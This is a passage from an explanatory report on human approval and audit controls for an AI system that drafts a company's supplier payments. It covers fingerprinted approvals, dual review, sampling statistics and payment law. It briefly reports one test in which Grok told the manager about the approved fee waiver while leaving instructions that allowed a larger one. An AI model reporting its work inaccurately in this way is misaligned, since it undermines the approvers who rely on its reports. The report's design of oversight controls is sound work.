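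The software then calculates a fingerprint of the payment details, a short code that changes if any character in them changes, and stores it with the approval. Just before release, the payment program recalculates the fingerprint from the instruction it is about to send. If the two codes differ, the approval is void and the program does not send the payment.

An approval should be void even when the amount falls, because an agent can reduce a payment by mistake, and a payment that is slightly too small may leave a loan open. This rule can also stop a correct payment. In Sol's five breaches below the approved amount, the agent paid $33,953.34 to settle a truck loan, which was the correct figure, although the manager had approved $33,973.81. If an approver will accept a range, for example because an invoice is in euros and the exchange rate moves, she can approve the exact amount in euros and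 a maximum in dollars.

Larkfield's approvals expire at the end of the next working day. A credit note or a notice of new bank details could arrive before then without changing the fingerprint, so the payment program checks again for both, and for earlier payments, just before release. Because approvals expire so soon, Larkfield has to review invoices close to their due dates instead of approving them weeks ahead.

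Each approval can be used only once. If the connection drops just after the payment program sends an instruction, the program may be unable to confirm whether the bank received it, and resending it could pay the supplier twice. The program therefore marks the approval as used before it sends anything, and an employee checks unclear cases against the bank's records.

A payment that runs out of time stays blocked, which could cause trouble if, for example, the payroll approver is ill on payday. Hua and colleagues allow exceptions under conditions set in advance, but the human user, not an agent, must authorise each one. Larkfield could give its finance director a similar power, provided each exception names one exact payment and the software records her reason for using it.

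### A payment that changes between two approvals

Northgate, a supplier of commercial ovens, bills Larkfield $64,000. The amount requires dual approval, so the software sends the proposal to the finance manager and the operations director at the same time.

| Time | What happens | Valid approvals | Can the payment go out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | The AI system proposes $64,000 (version 1) | 0 | No |
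| 10:05 | The finance manager approves version 1 | 1 | No |
| 11:20 | Northgate sends a $1,200 credit note for a damaged door, and the AI system proposes $62,800 (version 2) | 0 | No |
| 11:30 | The operations director approves version 2 | 1 | No |
| 14:10 | The finance manager approves version 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 14:11 | The payment program repeats its checks and sends $62,800 | Both used | No |

At 11:20, the finance manager's approval becomes void, because otherwise the payment could go out with two approvals for different amounts. If the operations director still has version 1 open and clicks "approve", the software rejects the approval and shows her version 2.

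The finance manager's second review can be quicker because the software marks the changes. The software must find them itself by comparing the two versions field by field. If it relied on the AI system's description, she might read "amount reduced by $1,200" and miss a new account number that the description left out.

Like any amended proposal, the new version goes through the routing tests again. If the credit note had been for $15,000, the new amount of $49,000 would need only one approver, unless another test required two. That approver would still have to approve version 2.

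Restarting approval after a payment changes costs little. If one in 20 of the 200 monthly payments in the dual tier changes after the first approval, approvers repeat ten reviews a month, which costs $50 to $200 at $5 to $20 per review.

### The European rule on amount and payee

European payment law has a similar requirement, called dynamic linking, for when a bank's customer authorises an online payment. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of a 2018 EU regulation, requires the bank or other payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code, such as a number sent to the payer's phone, must be specific to both, and any change to either invalidates it. Each code also works only once, according to *Understanding Dynamic Linking in PSD2* by Twilio, a company that sells authentication services.

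The regulation doesn't require a particular technology. Its preamble lists one-time passwords and digital signatures among the possible methods (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018).

| | Larkfield's approval | Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Payee, account, amount, currency and invoice | Payee and amount |
| Effect of a change | Voids every approval | Invalidates the code |
| For a batch | Fixes every payment | Fixes the total and the payees |
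| Who enforces it | Larkfield's payment program | The payer's bank or other provider |

Larkfield needs both checks because they work at different points. Its own approval settles whether it should make the payment, while the bank's code confirms that Larkfield agreed to send this amount to this payee. If Larkfield approves a fake invoice, the bank's check will work as intended and the fraudster will still be paid in full.

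The batch rule is weaker than the rule for single payments. Suppose a batch contains $1,800 for a printer and $300 for a florist. If someone swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, so on a literal reading the code remains valid. Covering a whole batch is harder because one file may contain thousands of different account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. Larkfield can avoid the problem in its own software by calculating the fingerprint from the complete list of payments, with each account next to its amount.

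Naming the payee also does little good if the account belongs to someone else. Providers in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name on euro transfers since October 2025, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). A new EU regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers, probably in 2029.

These rules assume a person is there to authorise the payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* asks whose identity the bank authenticates when an AI agent starts the payment. The article suggests that a customer might authenticate once and let the agent reuse that authority, or put certain merchants on a trusted list so that later payments to them need no authentication. Whether either approach would be enough depends on how closely it meets the law's requirements in substance. Larkfield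 mostly avoids the question because its AI system only drafts payments, and an employee authorises them with the bank. It should still be wary of trusted lists, because they would remove the bank's check on payments to its regular suppliers.

### What the approver sees

A fingerprint proves that a payment matches the stored approval, but it can't prove that the approver saw the same details on her screen. If the AI system produces the text she reads, that text may differ from the instruction it drafted. In one Bank-World attempt, Grok correctly reported the $138.40 fee waiver the manager had approved, but left instructions for the loan department that permitted a waiver of $250, which a manager who read only the report would have missed.

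Larkfield's approval screen therefore takes the payee, account and amount directly from the instruction that the payment program will send. Next to them, it shows the account number from Larkfield's supplier records and the invoice as it arrived. The AI system can't edit any of these, but it can add a note, which appears separately under its own label.

Human approval can fail when the screen shows a different transaction from the one being approved, as happened in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. On 21 February 2025, Bybit employees went to approve what seemed to be a routine transfer, and the screen showed a legitimate transaction with the intended destination, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They approved a different transaction, and thieves took the money. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible.

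Several people signed the transaction, as Bybit required. Their approvals were genuine and applied to the transaction that took effect. Another signer looking at the same display would probably have approved it too, which is an extreme case of dependence between approvers. Bybit (2025) said that outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in to its own infrastructure. A company can therefore keep its own systems secure and still show its approvers false information if the display depends on someone else's software.

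The signers could also have verified the transaction on a separate device. They approved it without checking the full details there, according to an investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. The exchange's AI system for spotting suspicious withdrawals didn't prevent the theft either. One security researcher told the magazine that a transaction may look normal to such a system if an attacker has gained access by deception.

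Larkfield can add an independent display for its largest payments by having the bank hold each one until an approver confirms it in the bank's app. The app shows the amount and account that the bank has received, so it would expose a false figure on Larkfield's screen. To make sure the approver reads it, Larkfield could have her type the amount and the last four digits of the account from the app into the approval record, where the software compares them with the approved payment. At half a minute each, 200 payments a month take 100 minutes, which costs $200 if a senior manager does this at $120 an hour.

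The approver still has to compare the account with Larkfield's supplier record. If a fraudster has already changed that record, both displays will show his account number, and only the earlier phone call to the supplier can reveal the fraud.

### Who may configure the agent

The person who configures the AI system writes its instructions, chooses the model, connects it to Larkfield's records and sets its confidence cut-off. That person can influence thousands of payments without appearing in the history of any of them. COSO treats this as a segregation of duties issue, and its guidance recommends separating configuration from approval.

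Suppose the employee who configures the AI system can also approve payments of up to $50,000. She could instruct it to propose a monthly $9,000 consulting fee to a friend's company, then approve the fee herself. The records would name the system as the preparer and her as the approver, so two separate parties would appear to have handled the payment.

Even an honest employee should not do both jobs. If she misunderstands a supplier's discount clause and writes that mistake into the instructions, the wrong amounts will look right to her when she reviews the invoices. She may also want the system to look successful, particularly if Larkfield judges her work by how few of the system's proposals approvers reject.

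She probably knows the system's weaknesses better than anyone, which is a reasonable argument for letting her review proposals. But Larkfield can use that knowledge without letting her approve payments. She can investigate rejected proposals, tell approvers which kinds of invoice the model misreads and help design the planted errors.

Larkfield gives the job to a systems accountant who can't approve payments or add suppliers. When she wants to change a setting, the financial controller, who doesn't approve the AI system's payments either, reviews the exact change. The software applies only the version he approved, so if the wording changes afterwards, he has to approve it again. The routing rules and the payment program need the same protection, because an administrator who can turn off the fingerprint check can get an altered payment through without forging an approval.

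Keeping configuration separate from approval is hard for a small company. If three people work in finance and one configures the system, the other two have to approve every large payment, and nothing above the threshold can go out while either is on holiday. The owner or an outside accountant could fill in for whoever is away. Using the person who configures the system would be easier, but it would remove the separation just when fewer people are around to notice a problem.

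The separation also has to cover agents that work together. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes an unnamed technology company whose agents worked on four software platforms. No single agent had conflicting permissions, and every access review passed. But nobody reviewed the combined result, and in 87 cases the company paid more in sales commission than it earned on the deal. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, an accounting firm that advises companies on such controls, and their account gives no details that would let anyone check it. The case plausibly illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

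At Larkfield, one agent might set up new suppliers while another drafts payments. An employee who configures both can create a supplier and draft payments to it, even though neither agent can do both. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend checking segregation of duties across the whole transaction. They also recommend controlling access to the software that passes work between agents, controlling changes to that software, and keeping a list of every agent, including those that employees build themselves with simple tools. A buyer at Larkfield who builds a small agent to fill in proposals also configures it, so he can't approve what it produces.

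### Trying to get a bad payment through

Larkfield should test the payment program before relying on it, and again after every change to its settings. Rupawalla tested Bank-World's own checks with missing and late approvals, and with approvals for the wrong amount, for the wrong account or from the wrong person. Other tests repeated a payment or changed an amount by one cent.

Larkfield can run similar tests on a copy of the payment program connected to a dummy bank account. It should add cases specific to its own rules, such as an expired approval, the same person approving twice, and one approval for version 1 combined with another for version 2. The program should refuse all of these payments. The tests should also include a correctly approved payment, which the program should send, because a program that refused everything would pass all the other tests.

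## Tightening and relaxing review over time

Larkfield set its thresholds and sample sizes using assumed error rates. After a few months, it has results from its own reviewers and can use them to review some payments less and others more.

Larkfield gets about 100 freight bills a month from ten regular carriers. The bills average $4,000, and an approver reads every one. If she goes months without finding a mistake, Larkfield will want to batch the bills and read only a sample. It needs to know how long the clean record must be to justify that.

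### The rule of three

Suppose 1 percent of freight bills are wrong and the approver never misses an error. The chance that 300 bills in a row are correct is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If she finds 300 correct bills in a row, the error rate is therefore probably below 1 percent, which statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound.

For n clean reviews, the upper bound is the error rate p that solves this equation:

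**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

When p is small, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, np must be about 3:

**Upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n**

This is the rule of three. By this rule, 300 clean items support the claim "below 1 percent", and 3,000 support "below 0.1 percent".

A real approver misses some errors, so some of the bills she finds correct are wrong. Larkfield allows for this by dividing the bound by her detection rate.

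| Clean reviews | Perfect reviewer | Catches 70 percent | Catches 13.6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 1.4 percent | 7.4 percent |
| 1,200 | 0.25 percent | 0.36 percent | 1.8 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.14 percent | 0.74 percent |

The last column assumes that the reviewer catches errors as often as Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands. Even if such a reviewer finds no errors in 3,000 bills, the true error rate could still be 0.7 percent.

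The rule assumes that errors are independent. If 300 bills come from one carrier and share a layout, they are little more than one test of whether the AI system can read that layout.

The 3 ÷ n bound also requires a record with no errors. One error raises it to about 4.7 ÷ n, so one wrong bill in 300 supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.6 percent. Larkfield should choose the class of payments before it looks at the results. If it checked 300 items in each of 20 classes, and each class had a 1 percent error rate, it would expect about one class to show no errors by luck.

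### How much evidence is enough?

Larkfield permanently loses half of what it pays out wrongly, so a wrong $4,000 bill costs it $2,000. A review costs $5, so reviewing every bill is worth the money if the approver stops at least one such bill in every 400 reviewed.

By the rule of three, 1,200 clean reviews suggest that she stops fewer than one in 400. The general formula is:

**Clean reviews needed = 3 × loss from a wrong payment ÷ cost of a review**

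That takes a year at 100 bills a month. Larkfield would need 3,000 clean reviews for $10,000 payments and 15,000 for $50,000 payments. A good record can therefore justify lighter review of fairly small, frequent payments, but it will rarely be long enough for large ones.

The formula doesn't include the approver's detection rate because its two effects cancel out. If she is careless, her clean record is weaker evidence that the bills are good, but her reviews are also worth less. Larkfield can therefore conclude from 1,200 clean reviews that her reviews cost more than they save, but not whether the bills are very good or she is missing the errors. If she is missing errors, Larkfield should improve the review before considering whether to drop it.

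### Measures that inform and measures that mislead

The rejection rate can't show which of those two explanations is correct. The table compares two possible months in Larkfield's single tier of 1,800 payments, leaving out false alarms.

| | Careful approver, good proposals | Inattentive approver, poor proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 18 | 90 |
| Detection rate | 70 percent | 14 percent |
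| Proposals rejected | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Wrong proposals released | 5.4 | 77.4 |

Both approvers reject 0.7 percent of proposals, but the second releases 14 times as many wrong ones. Planting errors among the proposals would reveal the difference. Larkfield could also have a colleague reread 100 randomly chosen approved payments a month without seeing the approver's notes. If the colleague catches 70 percent of the errors, she would usually find none in the first approver's payments and about three in the second's. The rereading costs $500 a month.

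Other common measures have the same weakness.

| Result | Hopeful explanation | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few reversed payments | Few wrong payments go out | Nobody looks for them afterwards |
| Few exceptions | The AI system has improved | Someone changed the cut-off |
| More entries posted without review | The model is more reliable | Someone loosened the limit |
| Fast reviews | The documents are clear | Approvers skip checks |

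COSO's suggested measures for automated posting include reversal rates, override rates and the age of unresolved exceptions. Larkfield can use these to spot a change, but it then has to examine actual payments to find the cause. COSO expects organisations to rely increasingly on several measures, each with its own acceptable range, because a single pass-or-fail figure works poorly for AI systems.

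### What restarts the count

A year of clean freight bills is evidence about the AI system that read them. If Larkfield switches to a new model or rewrites the prompt, it has a different system, and the count of clean bills restarts from zero. If one carrier redesigns its invoices, the count restarts for that carrier alone. In one of COSO's examples, a procurement team's AI tool read unfamiliar wording in a supplier's new contract template as "no discount". The team then had software flag every new template.

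COSO advises organisations to reassess the risk before a change takes effect, including changes by an outside vendor. In another of its examples, a legal team used AI to find clauses in contracts, and an update to the vendor's text-recognition software made the results worse. The team restored the old version within 24 hours of noticing, but it found the problem through a quarterly check, so a fault like that could go undetected for up to three months.

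Restarting the count after each adjustment could keep Larkfield from ever reaching 1,200 reviews. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), a guide to the costs of AI agents, says that agents in regular use often need adjusting every couple of days. Larkfield gets about five freight bills a working day, so at that rate it would complete about ten reviews before the count restarted.

Larkfield can recover most of the evidence by running each new version on 1,200 old bills that people have already checked. If the new version proposes the same payment for 1,190 of them, someone needs to read only the other ten. This test can't find errors that the approver missed the first time, and the old bills don't include layouts that carriers have introduced since. Larkfield should go back to reading every new bill for a few weeks after a major change, even if the new version passes.

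### Normal, tightened and reduced inspection

Factories have long had rules for changing how much they inspect. Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026) traces the best-known set to a US military standard, MIL-STD 105. The current version, the International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-1, 2026), covers records and administrative procedures as well as goods.

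Under the standard, inspection starts at the normal level. If too many batches fail, the inspector moves to tightened inspection, which is harder to pass. If quality stays good, the inspector may move to reduced inspection, which uses smaller samples. The middle column below follows the chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, and the last column adapts the rules to Larkfield's daily batches.

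| Change | ISO 2859-1 | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive batches fail | Same |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive batches pass | Same |
| Normal to reduced | A running score reaches 30 | 20 consecutive batches pass, with no more than 2 wrong payments found in total |
| Reduced to normal | 1 batch fails | Same |
| Tightened to no sampling | 5 batches fail during tightened inspection | Same, and people review every payment individually |

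The next table compares Larkfield's normal daily sample with the other two levels. It assumes, as before, a batch of 384 payments and a reviewer who catches 70 percent of the errors in the sample.

| Level | Sample | Wrong payments allowed | Cost a day | Chance of passing with 1 percent wrong | Chance of passing with 5 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 24 | 0 | $120 | 84 percent | 42 percent |
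| Normal | 60 | 1 | $300 | 94 percent | 36 percent |
| Tightened | 120 | 2 | $600 | 97 percent | 18 percent |

If the error rate stays at 1 percent, the chance that two batches fail in a given five-day week is about 3 percent. If it rises to 5 percent, the chance is about 94 percent, so Larkfield would almost certainly tighten its review within a week. The tightened level doubles the sample, which makes it better at both passing ordinary batches and stopping bad ones. Larkfield doesn't use it all the time because it also doubles the review work.

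Larkfield's rule for reducing review is stricter than requiring a run of passes. The older military standard moved to reduced inspection after ten consecutive batches without a rejection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Between Normal, Reduced, and Tightened Inspection (Military Standard 105E, ANSI/ASQ Z1.4)*. At Larkfield, ten passes in a row would happen more than half the time at the usual 1 percent error rate, so they would show that nothing had gone badly wrong, but not that the AI system had improved. At that same error rate, the chance of finding two or fewer wrong payments in 20 days of samples is below 1 percent.

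Reduced review saves $180 a day. If the reviewer finds a wrong payment among the 24 she reads, she reads another 36 that day and applies the normal limit. Larkfield then stays at the normal level of review. If errors return to 1 percent, she finds a wrong payment after about six days on average.

ISO makes the switch to tightened inspection automatic but leaves reduced inspection to the discretion of whoever is responsible. Larkfield's software likewise doubles the sample automatically, but the financial controller must approve any reduction. ISO also applies the rules separately to each production process, so a new model starts again at the normal level.

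The 2026 edition adds skip-lot inspection, in which the inspector accepts some randomly chosen batches without inspecting them. An ISO (2005) standard describes the method as suitable for high-quality products from suppliers with effective quality controls. It would be a poor choice for Larkfield because a redesigned invoice can put 16 errors into one day's batch. If that batch is skipped, all 16 payments go out unsampled. A sample of 24 costs only $120 and would usually include at least one of the errors.

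### Threshold creep

Larkfield can also relax review by changing a setting. In COSO's example of an AI system that automatically posts matched accounting entries, several people have to approve any change to the confidence threshold, and staff have to check a sample of entries afterwards. The company also has to log the evidence and keep monitoring the model for changes in behavior.

One reason to take these precautions, even for one number, is that COSO lists "threshold creep leading to over-automation" among the main risks of automated posting, though it doesn't explain the phrase.

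Suppose 1 percent of automatically posted entries are wrong, and a manager lowers the confidence threshold from 95 to 94 percent. This lets through 1 percent more entries, and one in ten of those is wrong. Staff then check a sample of 300 posted entries. The expected number of errors in the sample has risen only from 3 to 3.3, which is too small a difference to notice, so the manager lowers the threshold again the next month. After ten such steps, the number of wrong entries has doubled, even though the sample looked fine each time.

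Larkfield can prevent this by sampling only the entries that the old threshold would have held back. A sample of 60 of those would contain about six errors, enough to notice. It can also compare each new setting with the one it originally tested, instead of with last month's. Finally, each change could expire after six months unless someone makes the case for it again, much as COSO recommends expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts.

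The same thing can happen to dollar thresholds. Ten increases of 10 percent would raise the batch tier's limit from $2,000 to almost $5,200.

### Should fixed limits replace approvers?

If an AI system keeps a good record for long enough, a company might stop requiring human approval for its payments and only limit what it can do. JPMorgan and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card tested such limits in a trial they announced in November 2026. In *JPMorgan, Hyundai Card test AI agents that can execute forex deals*, Singh reports that AI agents arranged currency exchanges between hypothetical subsidiaries. Transactions within set limits went ahead automatically, while requests outside them went to a person or were rejected.

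iProUP's *JPMorgan prueba agentes de IA que hacen pagos y cambian divisas* (2026) reports that Hyundai Card's agent had to top up the Frankfurt subsidiary's balance with pounds from London whenever that balance fell below €4.5 million. The agent compared quotes from three banks, two of them simulated, and could buy up to €800,000. In one demonstration, the system blocked an exchange that would have left too few pounds in the London account.

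Wee Kee Toh, who works on the platform at JPMorgan, described the approach as drawing "a box around the agent", according to CryptoPotato's *JP Morgan and Hyundai Card Tests AI-Powered Payments Without Humans*. He said the agent could never act outside it.

There is a good case for the box. Software applies a limit to the ten-thousandth payment as it did to the first, while Larkfield's approver misses three errors in ten and may miss more when she is tired. A limit also caps the loss from a single payment, whatever the agent's reasons for making it. It works at night too, when a subsidiary may need euros and no approver is awake. Companies already trust fixed conditions for some transfers. PYMNTS's *BMW Helps JPMorgan Drive Blockchain-Based FX Payments* reports that BMW exchanged euros for dollars between Frankfurt and New York in December 2025 with no manual step.

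Supporters of limits can also point to the cost of human review. McKinsey estimates that this review accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable costs of a bank's customer-service agent. These costs exclude computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey also says oversight may become less necessary for predictable tasks with few compliance requirements.

At Larkfield, reviews cost about $1,080 a day, or $2.16 for each payment the AI system proposes. People read about 35 percent of the payments, which is high compared with the 10 to 20 percent of cases McKinsey expects experts to review when agents handle new bank customers.

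Oversight's share of total cost is a poor guide to whether it is worth having. If the price of running the model halved, that share would rise even though the reviews cost the same and caught the same errors. McKinsey's main advice is to reduce the number of exceptions and simplify reviews, not to abolish reviews. In its illustration of opening a bank account, agents cut the cost per customer from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people still overseeing the work.

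The case against relying on limits is that a good record is weak evidence about rare losses. Suppose one small payment in 10,000 is a misdirected insurance premium that leaves a warehouse uninsured and costs Larkfield $200,000. There is a 74 percent chance that 3,000 payments would include no such loss, so the record would probably look perfect. Yet the average loss is $20 per payment. An approver who caught 70 percent of these errors would save an average of $14 per payment, at a cost of $5 per review, while a limit on payment size would save nothing because these payments are small.

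Correlated errors are a bigger problem. Suppose an update makes the AI system match each small invoice to the wrong supplier. The day's 400 payments all go to approved payees, each is below $2,000, and they total the usual $200,000, so every payment is within the limits. Larkfield would lose about $100,000 in a day, after years without such an error. A person reading a sample of 60 payments would notice almost immediately. A rule that compared the payee with the purchase order would also catch the fault, but only if someone had thought to add it beforehand.

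Agents that deal with one another could spread such errors further. Tianyi Jiang, who runs the software company AvePoint, warns that one faulty agent could feed wrong information to others and set off a series of mistaken transfers before anyone can step in, according to the Greek news report *JP Morgan* (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, 2026). This was not observed in the trial, which used no real money. JPMorgan does not plan to test several agents negotiating with each other until 2027.

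Supporters of limits fairly reply that people are also bad at catching rare and shared errors. Three approvers at Citibank made the same mistake about the Revlon payment. A clean record doesn't prove that an approver would stop a rare loss or that the AI system would avoid one. Still, Wei You Pan argues in The Business Times that a human checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if people rarely intervene, provided the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

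The choice depends largely on who receives the money and who supplies the information. In the trial, both subsidiaries belonged to the same group, so a mistaken exchange might lose some money to fees and exchange rates, but the rest would stay in the company. The agent worked from account balances and bank quotes. Larkfield could reasonably use limits alone for transfers between its own accounts.

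Supplier payments go to outsiders, and the AI system relies on invoices those outsiders wrote. A limit of $10,000 would have allowed Larkfield to pay $9,200 for the shelves, because a limit checks only the amount, not whether 190 or 200 shelves arrived. For these payments, Larkfield should use limits to cap the damage and still have people read at least a sample of them.

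## What auditors, courts and regulators require

Larkfield's auditor arrives months after the approval and has only the record to go by. If it contains just a name and a time, the auditor can't tell that the approver compared the steel shelves with the goods receipt rather than clicking without checking.

### What an auditor looks for in a review

If Larkfield's shares trade on a US stock exchange, its managers must assess every year whether the company's controls keep its accounts reliable. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on the controls. The auditor follows AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies.

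Payment approvals fall within AS 2201 because its definition of internal control includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised. The auditor first assesses whether an approval would prevent or detect a material error if competent people with the right authority carried it out as planned, then tests whether they did. Asking the approver is not sufficient evidence under the standard, so the auditor also watches reviews, reads the records or repeats some of the checks.

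In a 2013 practice alert, the PCAOB's staff warned that a sign-off on a review by itself provides little or no evidence that the review works. The auditor needs to know who did the review, what they compared, how large a difference would have made them investigate, and what they did about the differences they found.

| Question | Weak record | Useful record for the shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed the payment? | A shared login | A named approver with a $10,000 limit who had no part in preparing it |
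| What did she check it against? | The AI system's summary | The order, goods receipt, invoice and credit note |
| How precise was the check? | "Looks reasonable" | Any difference in quantity, and price differences above the tolerance |
| What happened to differences? | Nothing recorded | Ten shelves missing, a call to the supplier and a $460 credit note |

Precision matters because a reviewer can carry out a vague check perfectly and still miss an error. Larkfield pays about $400,000 a month in freight bills. If a manager looks only at the monthly total and investigates changes of more than 10 percent, he can miss ten false bills for $4,000 each every month. Under the PCAOB alert, the precision of a review depends partly on its level of detail.

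A clean audit doesn't tell Larkfield how often its approver catches errors. Suppose the auditor picks 25 approvals at random and finds a complete record for each. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, as many as 11 percent of all approvals could still have incomplete records. If 1 percent of proposals are wrong, there is also a 78 percent chance that all 25 proposals were correct. In that case, the auditor has learned that the approver did the checks, but not whether she would catch an error. Results from planted errors would be much better evidence of whether she would, and Larkfield should offer them to the auditor.

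Fixed software rules are easier to audit than people. AS 2201 allows the auditor to test a fully automated control once and rely on that test in later years if the program hasn't changed and the controls over access and changes still work. Larkfield's routing rules and fingerprint check are good candidates for this approach, but a language model is a poor one because it can give different outputs for the same input and its supplier may update it.

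Small payments can matter to the auditor too. At the error rates assumed for Larkfield's batch tier, reviewers miss about 36 wrong payments a month among the exceptions, and another 71 go out with the rest of the batches. At an average of $500 each, these 107 wrong payments a month total about $640,000 a year, slightly more than the auditor's $600,000 materiality level. If Larkfield recovers half of that money and corrects its ledger, about $320,000 of errors remain. The remaining errors would exceed the materiality level if the error rate doubled and stayed doubled.

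The auditor also has to consider errors that haven't happened yet. Under AS 2201, a company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would fail to prevent or detect a material error in time. A year without a large loss therefore doesn't prove that the batch tier is sound. Month-end reconciliations can make up for some weaknesses in approval if they would catch the same errors soon enough.

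### Relying on the AI's output or repeating its work

Under COSO's definition, management relies on AI when it uses AI output as part of its evidence that a control over financial reporting works. In COSO's example of matching done by AI, an approval counts as reliance when it is based only on the AI's output, but not when a person repeats the match and documents the result.

If a company relies on the AI, COSO expects it to keep records of the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose any sample, and show how it resolved the exceptions. If a person repeats the work, the company may need less evidence about the AI itself.

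COSO calls this a working definition, and no company is legally required to adopt it. But many US companies use COSO's general framework for their annual assessment of controls, so their auditors will know its terms.

Under single approval, an approver may recalculate the amount due from the documents on her screen, but if the AI system chose those documents, she still relies on it not to have left any out. If it left out the credit note for the shelves, $9,200 would look correct against the invoice. Larkfield can avoid this by having ordinary software fetch every document with the same order number.

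Under dual approval, two signatures alone don't establish that a transaction was checked independently, because both approvers may have relied on the AI system's summary. If they start from different evidence, each repeats a different part of the work.

For batches, the reviewer repeats the AI system's work on the 60 sampled payments. COSO's definition allows this and doesn't specify a sample size. But Larkfield also uses the AI system's confidence to choose some of the exceptions, and no one repeats that choice. Because Larkfield relies on the AI system there, it needs to keep records of the model version, the cut-off and the tests that justified the cut-off. The daily samples show how many errors the confidence test failed to mark.

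### The records to keep

The records for each proposal should include the version that someone approved, the source documents as they were at the time, the results of the routing tests and the bank's confirmation of payment. The other records needed depend on whether review is single, dual or batch.

| Structure | Records |
|---|---|
| Single approval | The approver's name and limit, what she compared, any differences and how she resolved them |
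| Dual approval | The same for each approver, their decisions before any discussion, how the software chose the second approver and who settled any disagreement |
| Batch approval | The closed list, the exceptions and the reason for each, the random starting number, all 60 results, the acceptance rule and the decision to release or hold |

If a dual-review record omits the original decisions, it could show two approvals without showing that the operations director first rejected the payment. The batch-review record also needs the label showing that the other 324 payments were released on the basis of a sample.

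For areas of significant impact, COSO suggests logs detailed enough to support an investigation, including prompts, outputs, system messages, model versions and parameters. It also warns against documenting so much that the process becomes inefficient. If Larkfield's approvers spent half a minute writing a note on each of 1,800 payments, the notes would take 15 hours a month and cost $900. In most of them, the approvers would write only that everything matched. The software can record those checks automatically and prompt for a written reason only when something differs.

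Logs can also create a false impression of care. A record that an approver had the goods receipt open for 40 seconds doesn't prove that she read it. If Larkfield judged her by viewing time, she could learn to leave the document open while doing something else.

### Who bears the loss when a thief sends the payment

Good records of approval may not help if a thief goes straight to the bank. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted as law, decides who bears the loss from most fraudulent wire transfers out of business accounts. The bank normally has to refund a payment that its customer didn't authorise. However, the loss falls on the customer if three conditions are met:

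- The bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure for verifying payment orders.
- The procedure was commercially reasonable.
- The bank proves that it followed the procedure, and any written limits from the customer, in good faith.

A security procedure might require a password and a code from an employee's phone. To decide whether it is commercially reasonable, a judge considers what the customer asked for, how large and frequent its payments usually are, what else the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. A procedure also counts as commercially reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one that the bank offered, and agreed in writing to be bound by payments that pass it.

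A customer can still avoid the loss by proving that the thief was not someone it had trusted with payments, and did not gain access through the customer's systems or with information from a source the customer controlled. That is hard to prove when criminals have stolen an employee's password from her computer.

*Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014) shows how costly it can be to refuse dual control. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled money for property sales, made its transfers through BancorpSouth's online system. The bank offered dual control, in which one user creates a payment and a second approves it. Choice declined in writing, explaining that one or both of its authorised employees were sometimes out of the office. When Choice later asked whether the bank could block transfers abroad, the bank recommended dual control, and Choice declined again.

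In March 2010, criminals infected an employee's computer, stole her login details and used them to send $440,000 from Choice's account to Cyprus. Choice sued its bank and lost in a federal appeals court. The court found that dual control was a reasonable procedure for Choice, that Choice had refused it, and that the bank had followed the weaker procedure in good faith. It also let the bank seek its legal fees from Choice.

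This is a strong reason for a company to accept dual control when its bank offers it. However, banks don't always win when a customer has chosen weak security. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), another federal appeals court ruled that a bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable after thieves tried to take about $589,000 from a construction company. The bank had recovered about $243,000.

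The bank in that case set its system to ask security questions for every transfer above $1, which gave malicious software on the customer's computer many chances to record the answers. The system also gave the fraudulent transfers unusually high risk scores, but nobody acted on them. An approval threshold can fail similarly if it sends reviewers so many payments that they stop heeding the warnings.

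Larkfield's own two approvals may not be part of the bank's security procedure. If the bank accepts any payment that carries the payment program's password, a thief with that password can submit a $60,000 payment directly to the bank without either approver seeing it. Larkfield should therefore use the bank's dual control as well, for example by having an approver confirm each large payment in the bank's app before the bank sends it.

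Article 4A offers little protection if the fraud takes place before approval. If two employees approve a convincing fake invoice, Larkfield has still authorised the payment. Using the supplier's correct name may not help either, because the payee's bank can generally rely on the account number if it doesn't know that the name and number identify different people.

### What is unsettled when an AI agent initiates payments

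Larkfield's AI system drafts payments, and people authorise them. If a company gives an agent its bank credentials, it becomes less clear what the company has authorised.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code relies on the law of agency, which deals with what one person may do on behalf of another, to determine whether a company is bound by a payment made in its name. An AI agent isn't a legal person, and lawyers have usually treated software as a tool of whoever uses it. On that view, if an agent misreads an invoice and sends $9,200 instead of $8,740, the company has still made the payment and would have to recover the difference from the supplier.

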